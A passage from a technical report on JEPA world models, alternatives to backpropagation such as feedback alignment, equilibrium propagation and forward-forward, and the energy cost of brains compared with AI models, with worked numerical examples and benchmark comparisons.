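loss = ‖predictor(encoder(x), a) − encoder(y)‖²

Backpropagation then adjusts the weights. (Predictive coding has a similar name, but it is a rule for adjusting weights and could train many kinds of network.) In the video of the ball, the encoder can omit the leaves from the representation, so the predictor doesn't have to predict how they move.

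### Collapse and its remedies

The same freedom lets the encoder leave out everything. If it turns every frame into (0, 0), the predictor only has to output (0, 0) and the loss is zero, the lowest possible value. But a ball on the left and a ball on the right then have the same representation, so the model is useless. Researchers call this collapse. A model that predicts pixels can't fail this way, because training doesn't change the pixels it has to predict.

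An older remedy, which Meta's JEPAs for images and video use, gives the target its own encoder. That encoder's weights slowly follow those of the main one, for example:

target weights ← 0.99 × target weights + 0.01 × main encoder's weights

Backpropagation doesn't adjust the target encoder, so a training step can't lower the loss by moving the target towards the prediction. But the loss would still be zero if the outputs were the same for every input. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) notes that training this way doesn't in general minimize any well-defined objective, and that theorists only partly understand it.

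LeWorldModel instead adds a second term to the loss:

loss = ‖predicted representation − actual representation‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

Here Z is a batch of representations, and SIGReg measures how far they are from a bell-shaped distribution. It picks 1,024 random directions, finds where every representation falls along each one, and compares the spread with a bell curve. Constant outputs fall on a single point in every direction, so the penalty is large. The weight λ, normally 0.1, is the only setting that needs tuning, compared with six for the nearest earlier method. LeWorldModel did worse than two other JEPAs at moving an agent between two rooms, the simplest of its tasks, possibly because SIGReg pushes representations to fill a bell curve in many dimensions, which those of such a simple scene don't naturally do.

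An encoder can also lose just the information that matters. *AVL-JEPA* studies this problem, and *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) gives the example of a small pusher moving objects in a mostly static picture. An encoder that ignores the pusher and the objects can still predict well because the rest of the frame hardly changes. The remedy is an added loss term that requires the model to infer the action taken between two successive representations. This restored planning in small models but not yet in larger ones.

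This problem qualifies LeCun's argument. The prediction loss favours whatever is easy to predict, which in a mostly still scene is the background. The model needs extra information, such as the agent's actions, to learn which details matter.

### Planning by searching over actions

A trained world model can choose actions without any further training. The user supplies a picture of the desired result, and the planner looks for the sequence of actions whose predicted outcome is closest to that picture in the space of representations:

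best actions = the sequence a₁, …, a_H that minimizes ‖predicted representation after H steps − representation of the goal‖

Most of these systems search with the cross-entropy method. A typical setup for V-JEPA 2-AC, Meta's 2025 model for robot arms, works like this:

1. Draw 800 candidate actions at random.
2. Predict the result of each and measure its distance from the goal.
3. Keep the best 10 and draw 800 new candidates similar to them.
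4. After ten rounds, carry out the best action, take a new picture and start again.

Each decision therefore takes 8,000 predictions. *ForeSay* (2026) measured a median of 83.1 seconds per decision for this setup on one graphics card. The search uses more computation to reduce the number of actions taken in the real world, as Schema did when it planned inside its programs.

Looking further ahead is harder because each prediction builds on the last, so errors accumulate. But a short search can get stuck if, for example, an obstacle lies between a robot's hand and its goal, because every useful first move may take the hand further away. Most planners limit the accumulated error by carrying out only the first few actions before they plan again.

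### Savings in data, weights and planning time

When Meta released V-JEPA, its first JEPA for video, in 2024, it claimed that the model trained 1.5 to 6 times more efficiently than generative methods because it could ignore unpredictable detail instead of filling in the missing pixels. Even the top of that range equals about a year of ordinary progress, which Ho and colleagues estimated at sixfold a year for training compute.

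V-JEPA 2 followed in 2025. Meta trained the model's encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, froze it, and then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The result, V-JEPA 2-AC, could control a robot arm in places that were not in its training data. The method needs less robot data, which is expensive to collect, but that saving excludes the video used to train the encoder.

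VL-JEPA, which describes images and videos in words, provides a better-matched comparison. Chen and colleagues trained it alongside an ordinary model that predicts words, using the same vision encoder, data, batch size and number of training steps. VL-JEPA did better at captioning and classification with half as many trainable weights. It can also follow a live video by updating its representation as it goes and generating text only when the meaning changes. This cut the number of times it generated text by a factor of about 2.85, with similar quality.

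These savings depend partly on ordinary deep learning. VL-JEPA's predictor starts from eight layers of Meta's language model Llama 3.2, and its text encoder starts from a Google model. The first stage of training the full model took four weeks on 192 H200 graphics cards, or about 129,000 GPU-hours.

VL-JEPA also averaged 52.5% on eight video classification tests after 3.3 billion training samples, compared with 44.7% for the best rival, Perception Encoder, after 86 billion. But the two models had different training data. VL-JEPA's training videos were how-to videos, and it did best at recognizing individual actions and steps. On Kinetics-400, a more general test, it scored 64.8% and Perception Encoder scored 76.4%.

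LeWorldModel has 15 million weights and trains on one graphics card in a few hours. It plans in less than a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, because it represents each frame with about 200 times fewer tokens. DINO-WM also predicts in an abstract space, using a frozen vision encoder, so this result shows the benefit of a compact representation but doesn't show that predicting in an abstract space is more efficient than predicting pixels.

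When both models were limited to the same amount of computation for planning, LeWorldModel clearly beat DINO-WM at pushing a block in two dimensions and at moving a cube with a robot arm. Without that limit, DINO-WM did slightly better on the cube task, which has more complex, three-dimensional scenes. DINO-WM's encoder had been trained on about 124 million images, while LeWorldModel's was trained only on recordings of the task. A small encoder trained from scratch may therefore save computation in simple scenes but perform worse in realistic ones.

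In another test, LeWorldModel's prediction error jumped when an object teleported, but the increase was not statistically significant when an object changed colour. This is some evidence that the model kept physically important information and dropped surface detail, as LeCun's argument predicts.

*WA-JEPA* (2026) reports a new record for efficient planning, with a model that uses 1.9% to 5.6% of LeWorldModel's computation. The model generates actions and refines them using predictions, and it returns to a frozen, pretrained vision encoder.

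### RoboJEPA's scaling law

In late 2026, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) became the first paper to measure how JEPA world models for robots improve with compute. The researchers kept V-JEPA 2.1's encoder frozen and trained predictors of 22 million to 8 billion weights on 15,022 hours of video from 12 types of robot. The robot's actions are included for 6,692 of those hours, more than a hundred times as much robot data as V-JEPA 2-AC used.

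The prediction error L follows

L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C),

where C is training compute and E is the error that remains however much compute is available. An ordinary scaling law has a fixed exponent, but here the exponent changes with compute. Zholus and colleagues fitted the curve to models with up to 2 billion weights and used it to predict the error of the 4- and 8-billion-weight models. On recordings from a real robot, the predictions were off by 0.0006, compared with 0.0020 for the ordinary law.

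The curve also shows that adding compute alone won't reduce the error much further. On the fit for the real robot, increasing compute from 10^22 to 10^23 operations lowers the error only from about 0.23 to 0.22, close to the floor of 0.218. Zholus and colleagues think further progress needs more varied robot data rather than more weights. A better encoder might also lower the floor, but they did not train the encoder and predictor together.

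In simulation, new abilities appeared at different levels of compute. Models could move the arm to a target after about 10^20 operations and carry an object after about 3 × 10^20. They learned to get around an obstacle between 10^21 and 10^22, and only models above about 10^22 could push an object towards a target. On the obstacle task, larger models did reliably better only after training on ten-step predictions. When the models were trained to predict only two steps ahead, one with 300 million weights beat one with a billion.

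On a real arm, RoboJEPA planned towards a single picture of the finished task. Zholus and colleagues also tested two vision-language-action models, which take written instructions instead:

| Model | Goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | Picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π₀-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅ | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The comparison is a rough guide, because the models received different kinds of goals and different training. The word "lift", for instance, is rare in the recordings used to fine-tune the other two. RoboJEPA did worst on the hardest task, where π₀.₅ succeeded about twice as often. It also needed several seconds and multiple graphics cards for each plan. The study establishes that JEPAs improve predictably, but it can't show whether they need less compute than pixel-predicting models, because it includes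 none trained on the same data.

### AMI Labs and the 109-million-weight model

LeCun left Meta in 2025 and started Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris. The company raised about $1 billion in March 2026. LeCun considers large language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). In September Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president for world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (ClawBeat, 2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. AMI and its partners have explored uses in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors.

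In October 2026 Balestriero and LeCun reported one of AMI's public results, from a test of how closely a text model's representations agree with those of a vision model, DINOv2. A JEPA for text with 109 million weights beat Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger. The test did not measure how well the models use language, so the result does not show that a JEPA can do the same language tasks with far fewer weights.

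The test uses 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, DINOv2 picks the ten most similar pictures and the text model picks the ten most similar captions. The score is the average share of the ten that match, and random choices would score about 0.01. The JEPA scored 0.184 and Qwen scored 0.154, so fewer than two of the ten matched on average for either model. The result doesn't mean that the JEPA could replace a language model at a 660th of the size, because unlike Qwen it can't write an essay or answer a question.

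The more useful comparison is with a next-token model of the same size, which Balestriero and LeCun trained on the same texts. The JEPA learned to give similar representations to different descriptions of one picture. After 21.6 million samples it scored 0.109, about the same as the 0.111 that the next-token model scored after 900 million. They therefore claim that the JEPA needs 42 times fewer samples. Each JEPA sample contains three texts, so the reduction in text is only 14-fold. They did not score the next-token model earlier in training, so it may have reached 0.109 sooner, which would make both ratios smaller.

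Training the JEPA also requires data that identifies which texts describe the same picture. The JEPA itself received no images, but for most of its training data, another AI model wrote two of the three descriptions using the picture. When Balestriero and LeCun replaced those descriptions with a paraphrase written without access to the picture, the score in a smaller experiment fell from 0.107 to 0.060.

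### Models that predict what the camera sees

Generative world models predict observations, such as the next frame of a game, and have also greatly reduced the amount of data needed for training. The best-known line of work is Dreamer, which learns a model of an environment from recorded experience. An agent then practises by reinforcement learning inside the model, which predicts the results and rewards of its actions. After training, the agent chooses actions directly, without the thousands of predictions that a JEPA planner makes for each decision.

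In 2025 Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap used Dreamer 4 to train an agent that could obtain diamonds in Minecraft, a task that can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent learned entirely from recordings and from practice inside the world model. It outperformed an agent that OpenAI trained in 2022 on about 100 times as much data. OpenAI's agent was three years old by then, but the saving is still much larger than the one Meta claimed for V-JEPA.

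Dreamer also weakens LeCun's contrast between the two approaches, because it compresses each frame and predicts in the compressed space. Unlike a JEPA, it has to retain enough information to rebuild the frame, which prevents collapse but keeps some useless detail. Dreamer also requires rewards, whereas a JEPA planner can aim for any goal shown in a photograph.

Some products need to output pixels. Atlas, which the company World Labs released in September 2026, generates up to a minute of video from a few images and reconstructs real places in three dimensions. In *Atlas* (2026), World Labs reports that the model's performance improves with more training compute, but gives no scaling law. Zholus and colleagues had to train a separate generative network to show what RoboJEPA was predicting.

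A realistic video can get the physics wrong. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), which applies a JEPA to self-driving cars, says it is unclear whether generative models reliably capture physical laws or help with planning. LeWorldModel and RoboJEPA were not compared with a generative world model, so their results don't show which approach works better. A fair test would train both kinds of model on the same video with the same compute, then give them the same robot tasks.

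Even if one type of world model clearly outperforms the others, it might not lead to human-level AI. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says researchers don't know what a world model should represent or whether an internal model of physical reality would produce general intelligence (蒋, 2026, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*).

### A new objective or a new paradigm

All the JEPAs described here learn by backpropagation on graphics cards, so under the earlier definition of a paradigm they are still deep learning, with a new objective.

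Balestriero and LeCun's own mathematics supports this classification, because they show that next-token prediction has the form of a JEPA. If h is a language model's representation of the preceding text and w_v is its vector for token v, the loss when the next token is y splits into two parts:

loss = −h · w_y + log Σ exp(h · w_v), summed over every token v

The first part pulls the text's representation towards the vector of the correct token. The second penalizes high scores for all the other tokens, which prevents collapse. Balestriero and LeCun's JEPA differs from a language model in what it matches. A language model matches the start of a document with its continuation, which has the same author and style as well as the same subject, while the JEPA matches separate descriptions of the same scene, which share little else.

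Next-token prediction also penalizes collapse, in which every text has the same representation, whereas a JEPA needs an added safeguard against it. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) shows that under collapse the error in predicting representations falls to zero, but the next-token loss rises to that of a model that predicts from token frequencies alone.

The matched experiments partly support the reply that the change of objective is what matters. VL-JEPA needed half as many trainable weights as a comparison model that differed only in the objective and the parts it requires. The 109-million-weight JEPA scored 0.184, compared with 0.111 for next-token training on the same texts. But VL-JEPA's predictor is partly a language model, which shows how easily ordinary deep learning could adopt the objective and make similar gains.

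The gain may also shrink with scale. Balestriero and LeCun fitted a law for how well their text JEPA could match captions to pictures, and it accurately predicted the results of 85 new runs of up to 133 million samples. At 320 million samples, the law predicted that a model trained on pairs of different descriptions of a scene would score 0.118 higher than one trained on altered copies of the same text. The actual lead was 0.080, about a third smaller. By then the model had gone through the same images 31 times, so a lack of new data may explain the difference.

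## Learning rules that replace backpropagation

A JEPA changes what a network predicts, but it still learns by backpropagation. Other researchers keep the neural network and replace backpropagation. Any replacement has to solve the credit assignment problem, working out how much each weight contributed to an error. A weight in an early layer affects the output only through the later layers, so you can't tell from the activity around it whether it should rise or fall.

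### What backpropagation requires

Backpropagation solves the problem exactly, one layer at a time. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, write its main step as

δ_l = (W_{l+1}ᵀ δ_{l+1}) ⊙ σ′(a_l)

Here δ_l is the error signal for layer l, and W_{l+1} is the matrix of weights leading to the next layer. The ᵀ means the error passes through those weights in reverse. ⊙ denotes unit-by-unit multiplication, and σ′(a_l) is the slope of the nonlinear function, which for ReLU is 1 in an active unit and 0 in an inactive one. The rate at which the loss changes with a single weight is the error signal of the unit it leads to times the activity of the unit it comes from.

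Backpropagation sends errors backward through the same connections that carry signals forward. This is hard to imagine in a brain, where a synapse carries signals in only one direction. A brain would need a second set of connections whose strengths stayed matched to the first as it learned. It would also have to store each neuron's activity, and no layer could learn until the error had come back through all the later ones. Francis Crick raised objections of this kind in 1989.

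Al Mubasher and Awad count six such assumptions. Three are matching weights, stored activity and waiting. The other three are that an error computed at the output reaches every connection, that every unit has an exact slope (a neuron's spike has none), and that learning from a sequence can work backward through each moment in the sequence.

Backpropagation works well on graphics cards but not on devices that compute with light, voltages or vibrations. Engineers generally can't get exact gradients from a physical system, as Guo, Braun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning*. They can calculate the gradients in a digital simulation of the device instead, but small mismatches between the simulation and the device can build up over the layers and disrupt training.

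### Feedback alignment

Feedback alignment avoids the need for matching weights by putting a fixed random matrix B_l in place of W_{l+1}ᵀ:

δ_l = (B_l δ_{l+1}) ⊙ σ′(a_l)

The two-weight network from the start of the report shows the difference. Its weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, its input is 2, its output is 4 and the correct answer is 6. With a random feedback number of 0.5 and a step size of 0.01, one update goes like this:

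| Step | Backpropagation | Feedback alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Error at the output | 4 − 6 = −2 | 4 − 6 = −2 |
| Rate for w₂ | −2 × 2 = −4 | −2 × 2 = −4 |
| Error at the hidden unit | −2 × w₂ = −4 | −2 × 0.5 = −1 |
| Rate for w₁ | −4 × 2 = −8 | −1 × 2 = −2 |
| New weights | 1.08 and 2.04 | 1.02 and 2.04 |
| New loss (2 before the update) | 1.27 | 1.69 |

With a feedback number of −0.5, w₁ would move the wrong way, to 0.98, and the loss would stay at about 2. The network can still learn, because the forward weights adapt to the feedback. If the hidden value can be negative (without ReLU), repeated small steps push w₁ below zero. This makes the hidden value negative, which pulls w₂ down until it has the same sign as the feedback. The network ends with weights of about −2.1 and −1.4 and an output of 6, although its loss rises to 50 on the way. A wide network usually avoids such a rise, because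 its output layer still gets the exact gradient and can lower the loss while the other weights adjust.

Feedback alignment works on small images but does badly on ImageNet, a standard test with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Al Mubasher and Awad report that it reached about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy there. A variant called direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to every layer, so all layers can update at once. In Lin and colleagues' tests, it scored 44.2% on ImageNet with a 32-layer network, compared with 69.2% for backpropagation. With a small vision transformer, it scored 0.7%, compared with 73.6% for backpropagation.

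Lin and colleagues blame the fixed matrix, because the correct feedback changes with each input. They gave each layer a small extra network that learns to predict the final output from that layer's activity, and used that network's slope as the feedback. Accuracy rose to 61.3% and 66.3%. However, they had divided each large network into three modules and used ordinary backpropagation inside each one. Accuracy fell when they used more modules. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories, the 32-layer network scored 85.4% with four modules and 81.5% with 16, compared with 92.2% for full backpropagation.

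Weight Mirror does better by learning the backward weights. It sends random noise through a layer and strengthens each backward connection when the activity at its two ends rises and falls together, so the backward weights gradually come to resemble the forward ones. On ImageNet, a 50-layer network had an error of 23.4% with Weight Mirror and 22.9% with backpropagation. But Weight Mirror only solves the problem of matching the backward weights to the forward ones. The network still has to send errors back from the output, layer by layer, and store its activity until they arrive.

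### Predictive coding

Predictive coding began as a theory of the visual cortex. It lets a layer's activity differ from what the layer before it predicts, and defines an energy that adds up the differences:

E = ½ Σ ‖h_k − f_k(h_{k−1})‖²

Here h_k is the activity of layer k, and f_k(h_{k−1}) predicts it from the activity of the previous layer. "Energy" means a number that falls as the system changes, like the height of a ball rolling into a valley. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (Montanari, Bullo and colleagues, 2026) describes a wide range of brain models and physical devices in terms of such an energy.

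If only the input is fixed, the activities settle where every difference is zero, which gives the same result as an ordinary forward pass. To teach the network, the trainer also fixes the output at the correct answer. The activities then settle into a compromise, and each weight changes by the difference at the receiving unit times the activity of the sending unit, both of which are available at the connection.

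In the two-weight network, fixing the output at 6 gives an energy of ½(h − 2)² + ½(6 − 2h)². The first weight predicts a hidden value of 2, but an output of 6 requires 3. The energy is lowest at h = 2.8, which leaves a difference of 0.8 at the hidden value and 0.4 at the output. The updates are 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for w₁ and 0.4 × 2.8 = 1.12 for w₂. Both weights rise, as with backpropagation, but w₁ changes about 1.4 times as much as w₂ instead of twice as much.

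Under certain assumptions, predictive coding gives exactly the same updates as backpropagation. Al Mubasher and Awad report that a version based on these assumptions matched backpropagation on small images but needed about 100 times the compute, because an ordinary computer has to simulate the network's settling step by step.

### Equilibrium propagation

Equilibrium propagation, which dates from 2017, applies to any system that settles to a low energy, including some electrical circuits. Instead of fixing the output at the correct answer, it nudges the output slightly towards it. The system settles once freely and once with energy E + βC, where C is the cost of the current output and β is a small number. The weight update is

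Δw ∝ −(1/β) × (∂E/∂w after the nudge − ∂E/∂w before it)

In the two-weight predictive coding network, a smaller β brings the updates closer to backpropagation's, which are 8 for w₁ and 4 for w₂. The updates are 5.33 and 3.02 with β = 0.1, and 7.96 and 3.99 with β = 0.001.

The method comes so close to backpropagation because the settling carries the error backward. *PotentialEP* (Gower, 2026), a paper on generating images this way, shows that each layer's settled error is the next layer's error multiplied by the transposed weights, as in backpropagation. A physical device might do this quickly and with little energy in a single relaxation. But its connections would have to carry signals in both directions, and Guo and colleagues consider such connections difficult to build.

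The best result in Al Mubasher and Awad's survey is an error of 11.7% on CIFAR-10, about 0.6 percentage points higher than backpropagation's. The survey lists no full ImageNet result for equilibrium propagation or predictive coding, but by June 2026 Kerjan, Høier and Scellier had reported one in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*. They combined the two methods in a ten-layer network, which had an error of 33.8%, compared with 32.4% for backpropagation. In a smaller network, they found that the nudged phase worked best with about as many rounds of settling as the network had layers, so on a graphics card the method is much slower than a single backward pass.

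### Forward-forward

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularize backpropagation in the 1980s, proposed the forward-forward algorithm in 2022. It sends no error between layers. Each layer instead learns to tell real examples from false ones, such as a picture with its correct label and the same picture with a wrong label. The layer's "goodness" is the sum of its squared activities. Beigzad and Verma (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward–Forward Learning*, give the probability that an example is real as

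p(real) = sigmoid(Σ y_j² − θ)

where the y_j are the activities, θ is a threshold and the sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With θ = 2, activities of 2 and 1 have a goodness of 5 and a probability of 95%. Activities of 1 and 0.5 have a goodness of 1.25 and a probability of 32%. Training raises the goodness of real examples and lowers that of false ones. Gradient descent still adjusts the weights inside each layer, but its calculation stops at the layer's edge.

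The best forward-forward result on ImageNet in the survey is 26.2% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for a standard 50-layer network. The standard result comes from a different paper with its own training recipe, so the learning rule may not explain the whole gap. In *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, Chen (2026) built a stronger forward-forward system and compared it with a backpropagation network of the same design and training recipe. The forward-forward system trailed by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 and by 5.9 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories.

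Chen also found that tests on made-up data can give misleading results. In those tests, the forward-forward system went from slightly behind backpropagation with 5 categories to 2 points ahead with 50. On real pictures, it fell further behind as the number of categories grew, because the categories also became harder to tell apart.

Layer-wise training falls short of end-to-end backpropagation partly because a layer trained on its own can discard information that later layers need. *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (2026) reports that wider layers close this gap when networks are trained one layer at a time on unlabelled data. But doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights, which increases the compute needed for training. A fair comparison would use the same compute to train whatever network works best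 with backpropagation.

### How far the rules have scaled

The results that come with a backpropagation baseline have a clear pattern:

| Learning rule | Test | Accuracy | Backpropagation | Does an error signal reach earlier layers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight Mirror | ImageNet, 50 layers | 76.6% | 77.1% | Yes |
| Equilibrium propagation with predictive coding | ImageNet, 10 layers | 66.2% | 67.7% | Yes |
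| Direct feedback alignment, learned feedback | ImageNet, 32 layers | 61.3% | 69.2% | Yes |
| Direct feedback alignment, fixed feedback | ImageNet, 32 layers | 44.2% | 69.2% | Yes |
| Forward-forward | ImageNet | 26.2% | 76.2% (separate study) | No |

Al Mubasher and Awad say their view of this pattern would be proved wrong if a strictly local rule matched backpropagation on full ImageNet, or on a GPT-type language model, with comparable training compute. They had found no such result by June 2026. They count a rule as strictly local only if no error signal, whether exact, random or learned, passes through the network.

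Neither of the two strongest later results meets the threshold. Lin and colleagues' method, which broadcasts the output error, remains several points behind backpropagation. PotentialEP comes much closer, but on a smaller problem. Gower trained an image generator on CIFAR-10 and measured how far the statistics of its pictures differed from those of real ones. The distance was 3.64 with equilibrium propagation and 3.54 with backpropagation. However, errors still travel down through the layers, the pictures are tiny, and Gower simulated the network's settling rather than running it on a physical device.

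### Promised gains and measured gains

Advocates of these rules say they save memory, time and energy, and sometimes that they offer better ways to learn from new data. The usual argument for forward-forward is that it saves memory, because a layer that updates immediately doesn't have to store its activity for a backward pass. In principle, the memory for stored activity no longer grows with the number of layers. Chen tested this on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. The forward-forward system used 7.90 gigabytes and processed 138 images a second. Backpropagation used 4.18 gigabytes and processed 157 images a second, with the standard technique of splitting each batch into smaller pieces and adding up their gradients. Forward-forward might still save memory in much deeper networks.

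Parallel updates save time rather than computation. Lin and colleagues estimated that their method would make the backward pass 4.4 times faster in the 32-layer network, and that fixed random feedback would make it 14.4 times faster. Both figures assume that all layers update at the same time, so they include only the time of the slowest update. If the forward pass takes as long as the backward pass, the 4.4-fold speedup makes the whole training step only about 1.6 times faster. The extra networks increase total training compute.

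Energy savings depend on special hardware, which the next section covers. The ImageNet and PotentialEP results came from simulations, and Kerjan and colleagues say it is unclear whether a device could run their predictive coding network efficiently. Guo and colleagues designed a rule with hardware in mind. It changes all of a layer's weights at random, as evolution strategies do, and compares the results of two forward passes. The estimates are noisy, but each layer learns separately. This keeps the errors from building up with depth, which happens when the same method trains the whole network at once. The light-based network they trained was also simulated. Gower's work on PotentialEP suggests a saving that needs no new learning rule. Gower loaded an image generator trained by backpropagation into the settling network, which produced pictures of nearly the same quality.

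Learning rules that don't need a separate backward pass seem a natural fit for continual learning, in which a system keeps learning while in use. The best example in the survey is e-prop, a rule for networks that process sequences. Each connection keeps a fading record of recent activity at its two ends, and a signal from the output turns that record into a weight change. The network can therefore learn as data arrives instead of replaying the sequence backward. On speech sounds and two Atari games, e-prop narrowed the gap to backpropagation but didn't close it. Continual learning also requires retaining old knowledge, which new weight changes can still overwrite. The ImageNet and CIFAR results don't test this, since the networks trained repeatedly on a fixed set of pictures.

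### When synthetic gradients need fewer samples

Synthetic gradients have the strongest theoretical case for better sample efficiency. A small extra network at each layer predicts the error signal that backpropagation would deliver, so the layer can update without waiting for it. Researchers introduced the method in 2017 to save time, but largely lost interest because it showed no clear advantage over ordinary backpropagation.

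Zhang, Tang and Koyejo (2026), in *Is Backpropagation Optimal?*, show that it can also save data when feedback is noisy. Backpropagation passes on whatever feedback an example produced, including any luck. A good predictor passes on the average feedback for that situation. With n examples, the expected squared error in the estimated gradient is

(ρ² + ν²)/n + b²

where ρ² is the noise that a unit can't predict from what it sees, ν² is the variation that it can predict, and b is any systematic bias. Backpropagation has no bias. If ρ² is 9 and ν² is 1, its error is 10/n. A perfect predictor that removed all the noise would have an error of 1/n and need a tenth as many examples. But a predictor with b² = 0.1 would fall behind backpropagation after 90 examples, because bias doesn't average out.

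The saving requires a source of uncertainty, such as random rewards, randomness inside the network or sparse connections. Each unit must also receive enough information to predict its own feedback. Zhang and colleagues prove that no unbiased method beats backpropagation when units have this information but there is no uncertainty. They also construct cases in which the advantage of synthetic gradients is arbitrarily large. In their experiments, sparsely connected networks learned from fewer samples on a decision task with handwritten digits and on games with hidden information, provided the feedback was noisy enough.

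It's unclear whether this would help large language models, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test one. These models' layers are mostly densely connected, but their feedback is uncertain because many different words can follow the same text. Developers can also reduce noise by averaging over larger batches, so the method seems most useful where samples are hard to obtain, as in reinforcement learning.

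### Can a rule beat the gradient it approximates?

A rule that approximates the gradient can't be expected to learn much faster than one that follows it exactly. For a very small step of a given length, the direction backpropagation finds lowers the loss the most. In any other direction, the reduction is proportional to the cosine of the angle between that direction and backpropagation's. In the two-weight example, backpropagation moves the weights in the direction (8, 4) and feedback alignment in the direction (2, 4). The cosine is 0.8, so a small step of the same length with feedback alignment lowers the loss 80% as much. With a feedback number of −0.5, the direction is (−2, 4), the cosine is zero, and the loss hardly changes.

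PotentialEP's updates have a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with backpropagation's, so it should need about as many steps and as much data as backpropagation. Any saving has to come from making each step more efficient. The scaling results also support the objection. Weight Mirror improves on random feedback by approximating the true backward weights, and Lin and colleagues' learned feedback agreed better with backpropagation and scored higher than fixed feedback.

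The usual reply is that a better rule need not approximate the gradient. The gradient is the best direction only for a tiny step on the current examples, whereas a learning rule should be judged by how much a system has learned after many large steps. Predictive coding with a fixed output suggests how another rule might work, with the activities first settling on the values they should have and the weights then changing to produce them. In the two-weight network, the hidden value settled at 2.8. Moving w₁ to 1.4 and w₂ to about 2.14 would produce that value and an output of exactly 6 in one update. Backpropagation could also reach an output of 6 in one update with a step size of about 0.047, so an advantage would have to show up over many examples, perhaps as less interference between them.

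Kerjan and colleagues have not found such an advantage so far. On downsized ImageNet images, pulling the output directly towards the correct answer did significantly worse than their best nudging method, which follows the gradient of a standard classification loss. Nudging with a squared-error loss also did worse, so the choice of loss explains at least part of the difference.

Byrnes bases the forecast on the reply and treats the human cortex as evidence that a far more efficient rule exists. Researchers may be able to find that rule by automated search. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) starts from the observation that many classical local rules are simple polynomials. Hebb's rule, for example, changes a connection in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends. The method lists many such products of local quantities and learns how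 much weight to give each one. Such a search could find a rule that nobody would derive from the gradient, but if researchers evaluate rules with short training runs on small networks, they may select ones whose advantage disappears at scale.

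## Spiking networks, brain-like chips and the energy comparison

A fair comparison of the energy efficiency of brains and computers has to divide the energy each uses by the work it does. People often cite power alone as evidence that computers should work more like brains, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts while the largest AI data centres draw gigawatts. A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains, but it also answers an enormous number of people at once.

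### Energy per word, per answer and per education

*Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) compares the energy that brains and language models use per token. People converse at 100 to 300 words a minute, and a word is about two tokens. A brain runs on 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it uses 2 to 6 joules per token. Language models on an NVIDIA A10, an older graphics card, use a similar amount or less.

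The comparison favours the models because it includes any model that scores at least as well as GPT-2, a weak system from 2019, and because a person who is talking is also seeing, listening and keeping their balance. Data centres also save energy by processing many users' requests together, which a robot working alone can't do.

Even if a model and a brain use the same energy per token, they can use different amounts per answer. A person's brain uses 12,000 joules in ten minutes of thinking. At 4 joules per token, a model that reasons for 3,000 tokens uses the same amount, but one that reasons for 300,000 tokens uses a hundred times as much. By the rough estimate given earlier, GPT-6 Astra used thousands of times as much energy per game as a brain on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

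The gap is also large for learning. A human brain running at 20 watts uses about 3,500 kWh in twenty years. Olin-Ammentorp puts the training of a leading 2025 model at around 10^25 operations. If a data centre performs 3 × 10^11 operations per joule, a plausible figure for recent graphics cards, training takes about 9 million kWh, or about 2,600 times as much as the brain uses in those twenty years. However, a company can copy the trained weights to any number of machines, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning. If a million people use the model, its training takes about 9 kWh per user.

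Teaching a trained model something new can also take a lot of energy. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that fine-tuning takes 0.1% to 1% of the operations used in the original training. On the same assumptions, even 0.1% would use more energy than a brain does in twenty years, though methods that adjust only a small share of the weights use less.

Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain performs about 20 trillion operations per joule, counted at individual connections (synapses), which is more than most AI chips. The paper puts the number of synapses at 500 billion, but the result requires 500 trillion. The estimate also assumes that neurons fire only 0.7 times a second on average, so most connections are idle most of the time. Spiking networks try to save energy in the same way.

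### How a spiking neuron works

The units of a spiking network stay silent until an internal voltage reaches a threshold. The most common kind is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEP*, write as

V[t] = V[t−1] + (1/τ)(X[t] − V[t−1])

Here V is the voltage, X[t] is the input at time step t, and τ sets how slowly the voltage responds. When V reaches the threshold, the unit sends a spike and the voltage resets. Suppose τ is 2, the threshold is 1 and the voltage resets to 0. With a steady input of 1.5, the voltage rises to 0.75 and then to 1.125, so the unit fires on every second step. With a steady input of 0.8, the voltage never gets above 0.8, so the unit never fires.

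Spiking saves energy in two ways. A spike is either present or absent, so the receiving unit only has to add a weight, without multiplying. And when a unit is silent, the chip can skip both the addition and fetching the weight from memory.

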